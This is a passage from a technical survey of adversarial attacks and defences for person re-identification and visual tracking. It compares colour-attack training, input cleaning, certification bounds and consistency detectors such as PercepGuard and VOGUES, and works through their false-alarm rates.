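Adversarial training is slow because it has to compute attacks. In *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, Gong, Huang and Chen avoid this by training on pictures with altered colours. They noticed that a successful distance attack often makes the search return people in clothes of the wrong colour, so a network that relies less on colour should be harder to fool in this way.

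During training, Gong and colleagues' method occasionally turns a picture grey, or replaces one or two of its colour channels with a grey version or a sketch of its outlines. It sometimes changes only a random rectangle, so that the network adapts to the new versions gradually. They expect an attacker to respond by disturbing contours instead, so they add a second defence at search time, which shrinks each picture, enlarges it and shrinks it again before passing it to the network. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens a fine perturbation but leaves a person's outline mostly intact.

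The table gives rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 with each pixel value changed by up to 5. These searches also used re-ranking, a second pass that reorders the results by comparing them with one another.

| Defence | Clean | Iterative distance attack | Self-metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 13.2% | 17.6% |
| One-off retraining on attacked images | 86.4% | 46.8% | 48.3% |
| The same, with resizing | 86.3% | 60.6% | 64.9% |
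| Colour training and resizing | 90.6% | 66.9% | 86.5% |

Judging by the reported results, this defence offers the best trade-off of all the re-ID defences, because it loses no accuracy on clean images and doesn't require computing attacks. Gong and colleagues also report slightly lower scores for what seems to be the same defence, 61.3% and 85.6% under the two attacks. In that comparison, colour training alone reached 31.7% and 58.4%, so resizing accounts for much of the protection.

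The results depend on whether the attacker took the resizing into account. Gong and colleagues argue that the defence would still work if the system varied the sizes at random, even against an attacker who knew about it, but they report no test of this. The attacker has a straightforward response. Ordinary resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, so it is a matrix multiplication. If $A$ is that matrix, the attacker only has to compute the gradient of the loss for $Ax$ instead of $x$:

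$$\nabla_x L(Ax)=A^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=Ax}$$

If the sizes vary at random, the attacker can average this gradient over many sizes, just as designers of printed patterns average over viewing conditions. Resizing still destroys the finest details, so the attack might need a larger perturbation. But the published scores are best read as results against an attacker who doesn't expect resizing.

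Simple cleaning also performed poorly in the results that Zhou and colleagues list. Combining fewer colour levels with median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, left mAP below 7% under every attack. They also note that early defences of this general kind proved unreliable because they only hid the gradient from the attacker.

Colour training may also improve accuracy at new sites. When Gong and colleagues trained on Market-1501 and searched DukeMTMC-reID, colour training raised clean rank-1 accuracy from 36.1% to 42.5%, while the online adversarial training of 2020 lowered it to 23.6%. When they trained on DukeMTMC-reID and searched Market-1501, adversarial training raised accuracy slightly. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse with their own version of online training, which produced a small gain on DukeMTMC-reID and a loss on Market-1501. It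 is therefore unclear whether adversarial training helps or hurts ordinary searches at a new site.

### "Self-attack" training for infrared video

Some research uses the terms "attack" and "defence" for a different problem, in which nobody has altered the images. *Adversarial Self-Attack Defense and Spatial-Temporal Relation Mining* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats changes in camera, pose, background and sensor as the perturbation.

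One part of the network learns to bring out this variation until a classifier gives every possible identity the same probability. A second classifier checks that the features still contain the person's identity. The part used for searching then learns to recognise people despite this variation.

When Li and colleagues searched ordinary video for matches to infrared clips, rank-1 accuracy was 58.05% for the basic network, 58.92% with the defence module alone and 60.27% with the self-attack as well. In the reverse search, the self-attack added less than half a point. These tests used unaltered footage, so the gains are only weak evidence of protection from a deliberate attacker.

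### Cleaning video for a tracker

A single-object tracker offers the defender something that a re-ID search usually lacks, which is a sequence of similar pictures. Shuai Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, use it to estimate the perturbation in each frame and remove it while the tracker is running. If the tracker receives $y=x+\delta$ and the defence estimates the perturbation as $\hat\delta$, the cleaned frame is

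$$\hat x=y-\hat\delta=x+(\delta-\hat\delta)$$

Only the error in the estimate remains. On an unattacked frame, $\delta$ is zero, so a wrong estimate adds a perturbation. The researchers nevertheless report that their method also slightly improves tracking on clean video.

*LRR* (2024) rebuilds the frame instead. It learns a continuous function that predicts the colour at any position and time from the surrounding pixels in recent frames. It then samples new pixels from this function, guided by a text description of the target so that the rebuilt frame still looks like the object the tracker should follow. This should partly remove a perturbation that changes from frame to frame, but one that stays fixed to the target would be harder to remove because the recent frames contain it too.

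Speed matters more in tracking than in re-ID, where the defences above do nearly all their extra work during training. A cleaning method has to process every frame and share the time between frames with the tracker. If it falls behind, the tracker has to skip frames, which gives the target more time to leave the search area.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie and colleagues write that they knew of no adversarial training or certified defence specific to single-object tracking. For adversarial training, this is true only if the term means training the tracker itself. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024) uses attacks on a tracker's scores and boxes to train a separate network that cleans the tracker's input, but it leaves the tracker's weights unchanged.

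None of these defences would necessarily work against the umbrella. Input cleaning is meant to recover the scene as it was before somebody altered the picture, but the umbrella's pattern was physically part of the scene, so even a perfect reconstruction would preserve it.

### What a guarantee would require

The scores under attack in this section were all measured against particular attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them. None of the defences above is certified, which would require a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the result.

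For a re-ID search, the proof would need a bound on how far a perturbation can move the query's embedding. Suppose the nearest picture of the right person is at distance $d_1$, the nearest stranger is at $d_2$, and no allowed perturbation moves the embedding by more than $r$. By the triangle inequality, the right person's picture ends up no farther than $d_1+r$ and the stranger's no nearer than $d_2-r$. The right person therefore stays first if

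$$d_2-d_1>2r$$

With $d_1$ at 0.5 and $d_2$ at 0.9, $r$ must be below 0.2. Ordinary networks far exceed this limit. In the gallery attack by Bai and colleagues, the average distance between a query and its true matches rose by 0.62, so the embeddings of the altered images must have moved at least that far on average.

A useful bound is hard to prove even for a stable network. The simplest method takes the largest factor by which each layer could enlarge a change and multiplies these factors together. If each of 50 layers could enlarge a change by at most 10%, the bound would be a factor of about 117, although the worst cases for all the layers would hardly ever occur together.

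Tracking adds another difficulty, because each frame's search area depends on the previous result. A proof that one frame's box is wrong by at most 2 pixels would still allow an error of 60 pixels after 30 frames if the errors could add up. A useful proof would have to cover the whole sequence, including how the tracker recovers from errors.

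## Checking tracking results for signs of an attack

A system that can't prevent an attack may still detect it. Consistency checks don't change the tracker or re-ID network, but compare its output with other evidence about the same scene. If an attack moves a woman's bounding box two metres to the left, the box no longer matches the position of her head, arms and legs, which reveals the attack.

Checking a tracking result against a second piece of evidence works only if the attack hasn't changed that evidence too, and an attacker who knows about the check will try to change both.

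### Comparing search results from several networks

An attack on a re-ID query usually leaves traces in the search results. Once the perturbation has pushed the query's embedding away from those of the person's other pictures, the nearest gallery images tend to show strangers who don't look much like the query or each other. Searching with the same query on a different network will tend to return different people, because the perturbation fits that network less well.

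*Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that looks for this disorder. It runs each query through several re-ID networks, called experts. On Market-1501, the attacker targeted AlignedReID, and the other experts were LSRO, PCB and HACNN. On DukeMTMC-reID, the target was LSRO, and the other experts were SPGAN, AlignedReID and HHL.

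The detector takes the 15 nearest gallery images from each network. It measures how similar the query is to each of them and how similar they are to one another. It also calculates how often the networks agree:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l\ne i}\mathbb{1}\big(S_{ij}\in\mathbf{S}_l\big)$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the $j$-th image that network $i$ returns, $\mathbf{S}_l$ is the list from network $l$, and $N$ is the number of networks. The term $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if $S_{ij}$ is in $\mathbf{S}_l$ and 0 otherwise. With four networks, an image scores 0.67 if two of the other three also return it.

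Four networks produce 540 numbers per query: 60 from comparing the query with the results, 420 from comparing the results with one another, and 60 from measuring agreement. A small neural network trained on clean and attacked queries uses these numbers to flag suspicious queries.

Wang and colleagues report an ROC-AUC above 97.5% in all cases, but it fell to 95.1% in one test that left the targeted network out of the experts. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked query gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. Against the mis-ranking attack, the detector reached 99.8% on Market-1501 and 99.2% on DukeMTMC-reID, and it labelled 98.5% and 95.3% of queries correctly.

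With AlignedReID as its only expert, the detector still labelled 95.2% of queries correctly, so most of the evidence comes from disorder within a single result list rather than from the extra networks. Using only the number of images that all four networks returned gave 91.7% accuracy.

The detector also worked on attacks it hadn't been trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it on each of four general-purpose attacks in turn and tested it on the other three. It labelled between 93.7% and 96.9% of queries correctly. But all four attacks follow the gradient of the same identity classifier, so they are closely related.

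An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make the results look orderly. When Wang and colleagues added this goal to an attack and gave the attacker every expert's weights, detection accuracy fell by only 3.5%. In a harder test, the attacker tried to make all the networks return the same wrong person. This succeeded for 211 of 3,368 queries, and the detector caught 88.6% of those. About 24 queries, or 0.7% of the total, therefore fooled every network and went undetected.

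This is the best result for any of these checks against an adaptive attack, but it depends on how hard it is to attack several networks at once. AP-Attack later achieved much better transfer by using two networks, so a newer attack might fool all the experts more often.

The test conditions also helped the detector. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't alter the gallery, and they searched only for people who were in it. If an operator searches for a woman who never passed another camera, every result will show someone else. The detector could easily mistake those disordered results for an attack.

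### Checking how a box moves

The simplest check on a tracker is a limit on how far a box can move between frames. *PerceMon* (2021), a monitoring tool for vision systems, includes a rule that an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%.

A careful attacker can stay within such a limit. In the earlier tracker hijacking example, the woman's box is 40 pixels wide and centred at 200, and the attacker replaces it in the next frame with one centred at 184. If both boxes are the same height, their IoU is 24/56, or 0.43, so the false box passes. The rule may also trigger without an attack, since detectors often miss objects in consecutive frames.

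*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, which uses an object's movement to check the detector's label. A recurrent neural network (one that processes a sequence step by step) predicts the object's class from only the positions and sizes of a track's boxes. For example, a person's box is usually tall and narrow, while a car's is wider and often moves faster. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the predicted class differs from the detector's label. Five frames are enough for a prediction.

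Man and colleagues mainly tested PercepGuard against attacks that made a vehicle's detector mistake another car for a person. On edited driving videos, it caught at least 99.6% of attacks that were not designed to evade it, and 85.7% of evasive attacks that used the largest patch. It raised false alarms on 5% of unattacked tracks. In road tests with a screen or projector, it detected 43 of 45 attacks.

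PercepGuard did less well in an independent test. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 attacked sequences in which the detector mistook cars for pedestrians, and its F1 score was 0.781. The F1 score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that caught 99% of attacks with 5% false alarms would score about 0.97 on an equal mix of attacked and normal sequences. The test was meant to compare PercepGuard with a rival defence, but the gap between 0.781 and 0.97 is large.

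PercepGuard is of little use against attacks that falsify an object's position but not its class. Man and colleagues expected it might detect tracker hijacking, because a shifted box could move unnaturally. In a later test with vehicles, however, it detected none of the hijackings, which looked like ordinary lane changes. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that subtly shifts boxes, and PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

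PercepGuard can't detect when two pedestrians swap identity numbers, because both tracks still move like people. It also can't check a person the detector misses, since there is no track to examine.

### Checking that each box contains a body

Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), who reported the test in which PercepGuard detected no hijackings, propose looking for a body inside each box. Their method, *VOGUES*, uses a pose-estimation network to find each person's head, torso and limbs, and draws a new box around these parts. It then tries to pair every body with exactly one of the tracker's boxes. A pair counts only if the two boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5, and VOGUES raises an alarm if any box or body is left over.

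This check would catch the hijacked box that passed the 30% rule. The false box is centred at 184, but the woman's body is at 204, so the IoU is only 0.33. If an attack makes the tracker lose her, as cooling-shrinking can, there is no box to pair with her body, which also raises an alarm.

An attacker could try to move the detected body parts along with the box. VOGUES therefore has a second stage that predicts the arrangement of body parts from earlier frames and compares it with the pose network's output. Detected bodies that an attack has moved often have missing joints or strangely stretched limbs.

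Muller and colleagues report that VOGUES detected 99.49% of simulated attacks on pedestrians. These tests used still images in which the researchers moved the tracker's box by 200 pixels, so they don't show how well VOGUES detects small shifts. In real tests with a projector, it detected the hijacking in all 16 videos of pedestrians and in 30 of 33 videos of vehicles. With only 16 videos, the true rate for pedestrians could be as low as 79%.

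An attacker who knew about VOGUES could always defeat it in edited video, but only with very visible changes, with pixel values changing by an average of 127 out of 255. The paper describes this attack as 49.9% stronger than an ordinary one in one place and 30 times stronger in another. Since 127 is about half of 255, the 49.9% is probably the average change as a share of the full brightness range.

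In real-world tests, Muller and colleagues detected every attack of this kind that fooled the tracker. But their projector, which cost about $200, was too weak to reproduce the calculated changes. They estimate that a bright enough projector would cost about $13,000 for night use and $375,000 for daylight. When they simulated an unlimited projector that could light only suitable surfaces, about 85% of attacks still succeeded. The protection therefore depends largely on what equipment the attacker can afford.

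VOGUES also compares boxes with bodies but does not compare identity numbers between frames, a gap that matters more for tracking people than these figures indicate. When two people swap numbers, each box still contains one body moving normally, so VOGUES has no mismatch to detect. Attacks that rely on deliberate walking never separate the boxes from the bodies, and after a successful Tracklet-Switch or BankTweak attack, the boxes are correct again.

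### Tests with the umbrella

The clearest evidence on adaptive attacks comes from *FlyTrap*, the umbrella attack on drones. Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard and VOGUES on videos from their first tests, then computed new patterns meant to avoid each check. The table gives the average alarm rates for four trackers.

| Check | Ordinary tracking | Ordinary umbrella | FlyTrap pattern | Pattern designed to evade the check |
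|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard almost stopped raising alarms. For the ResNet tracker, its alarm rate fell from 55.2% to zero. Evading the check didn't weaken the attack on average, since the average attack score on these videos rose from 53.6% to 57.3%.

VOGUES still raised alarms more than half the time, and evading it lowered the average attack score to 48.0%. But the alarms did not reliably indicate an attack. An ordinary umbrella, which also hides much of the body, triggered VOGUES more often than the evasive pattern did for three of the four trackers. The exception was the tracker built on AlexNet, for which the evasive pattern triggered alarms 77.9% of the time and the ordinary umbrella 75.6%.

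If 100 out of 10,000 umbrellas carried an evasive pattern, VOGUES would raise an alarm for about 52 of them and 6,564 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 0.8% of the umbrellas that triggered an alarm would carry an evasive pattern, compared with 1% of all umbrellas, so an alarm would be slight evidence against an attack. Lowering VOGUES's thresholds until ordinary umbrellas stopped triggering alarms would probably also let most of the evasive patterns through.

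Xie and colleagues had to adapt VOGUES to single-object tracking and train their own version of its second stage, because they found no released model. The original might do somewhat better, but any version that looks for a visible body will have trouble with an object that people normally hold in front of themselves.

### Feature points and physical motion

Another kind of check, used in PhyScout, relies on feature points, which are distinctive spots such as the corner of a sign that software can find again in the next frame. For a moving robot or car, the system uses its estimated movement to predict where each point should appear. It then compares the predicted positions $\hat z_i$ with the observed ones $z_i$:

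$$e=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i-\hat z_i\rVert_2$$

A large average error $e$ suggests that the estimated movement doesn't match the camera images. With a fixed camera, points in the background shouldn't move. A surveillance system could also follow points on the woman's coat. If they moved 4 pixels to the right while her box jumped 16 pixels to the left, the two movements would differ by 20 pixels. But points on a printed pattern move with the wearer like those on any other clothing, so they can reveal an attack only if the tracker's box moves differently.

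*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several kinds of reasoning to detect misclassified objects, so an attacker would have to falsify several properties at once. It is meant to be efficient enough for self-driving cars. Like PercepGuard, though, it targets misclassification, and a tracker that swaps two people's ID numbers has still classified both correctly as people.

VisionGuard looks for an attack's effect on the vehicle. The version that Xie and colleagues tested uses a statistical forecasting method to predict a drone's velocity from its recent movement, and raises an alarm if the prediction errors build up. This suits attacks whose effect changes from frame to frame, because a vehicle moves erratically when it reacts to a false object that appears and disappears. The umbrella has a steadier effect, and the drone approaches much as it would follow a person walking away.

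In a simulator, VisionGuard raised no alarm during the attack at any setting *FlyTrap* tested, even settings at which it raised false alarms during ordinary tracking. This suggests that VisionGuard may miss such attacks on drones that follow people, but the test used only one attack sequence of about 130 frames, or 13 seconds.

### What a small false-alarm rate means over a day

Muller and colleagues report false alarms on 2.98% of surveillance samples and 1.78% of driving samples. (They also give a total of 3.29%, which can't be right because it is higher than both. Weighting the two rates by their sample sizes gives 2.35%.)

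A rate of 2.98% sounds low, but a camera produces a lot of video. Suppose a system checks one camera once per second and has the same false-alarm rate. It makes 86,400 checks a day. If an attack lasts ten seconds and the system detects all of it, the day's alarms are:

$$\underbrace{10\times 1}_{\text{correct}}+\underbrace{86{,}390\times 0.0298}_{\text{false}}\approx 10+2{,}574$$

Only about 0.4% of the alarms would be correct, and a guard would receive more than 100 false alarms per hour. On most days there would be no attack, so every alarm would be false. To keep false alarms to one per day, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001%.

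Muller and colleagues suggest that a single alert should notify a guard and that several in a row should sound the alarm. Most of the false alarms in their tests came from errors in finding body parts, which can occur when lighting is uneven or something blocks the view. Those conditions often last for many seconds, so three false alarms in a row are likely to happen more often than the roughly two times a day expected if false alarms were independent.

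Waiting before flagging an anomaly also lets short attacks through. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes counting an anomaly as an attack only if it lasts longer than the tracker keeps an unmatched track, because the tracker wouldn't delete the track over a shorter gap. That makes sense for missed detections, but tracker hijacking can take only one to three altered frames, and the damage continues after the anomaly ends.

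False alarms are easier to manage in re-ID, because operators run far fewer searches than cameras record frames. If the multi-expert detector's errors were evenly divided between clean and attacked queries, it would flag 1.5% of clean ones. An operator who made 50 searches a day would get less than one false alarm a day on average.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. VOGUES only sends a warning. If a drone stopped following people whenever VOGUES raised an alarm, anyone could probably make it stop following them by opening an ordinary umbrella.

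### Comparing cameras and sensors

Operators can compare the tracking results from two cameras with overlapping views, since both should place the same person at the same spot on the floor. An attacker who alters only one video feed would make the results disagree, and a printed pattern that works from only one direction might do the same. The PapMOT patches generally failed when turned more than 15° from the camera, so a second camera at another angle would probably still detect the wearer correctly.

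Other patterns may not create such a disagreement. The advPattern clothing, for example, was designed using pictures from several cameras. Man and colleagues also point out that an earlier method, which compares camera views to detect attacks that disable a camera, remains vulnerable to other attacks on cameras.

A visible-light camera and a thermal camera provide more independent evidence because one records light and the other records heat. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between them as a warning sign. In the earlier example, a garment hid its wearer from the visible-light camera in 70% of frames and, independently, from the thermal camera in 60%. Exactly one camera would detect the person in 46% of frames ($0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6$), and the disagreement would raise an alarm. In another 42%, both cameras would miss the person, and their results would match those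 for an empty scene.

A garment that worked on both cameras at the same moments would cause fewer disagreements. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest the comparison but did not test it as a defence. The tests of PercepGuard and VOGUES didn't include a thermal camera, so they don't show how a visible-thermal check would perform against such a garment. The cameras would also often disagree when there was no attack. For instance, a person behind a window is clear to a visible camera but mostly hidden from a thermal one, because ordinary glass blocks most of the heat radiation that thermal cameras record.

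The closest evidence comes from a simulated driving test in which Man and colleagues gave PercepGuard two more measurements, the car's own speed and the relative speed of the object ahead. The attacker knew about PercepGuard and controlled different combinations of sensors.

| Sensors under attack | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
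| All three | 72.7% |

The extra sensors helped a lot when the attacker controlled only the camera. When all three sensors were under attack, PercepGuard did worse than the version that used only boxes, although that version had caught 85.7% of attacks on a different set of videos. Man and colleagues argue that coordinating an attack precisely across three sensors would be extremely difficult.

That argument is weaker for visible and thermal cameras, because one garment can affect both at once, so an attacker does not need to synchronise separate devices. The most useful extra measurement in the driving test was the vehicle's own speed, which would not help a fixed surveillance camera because the camera never moves.
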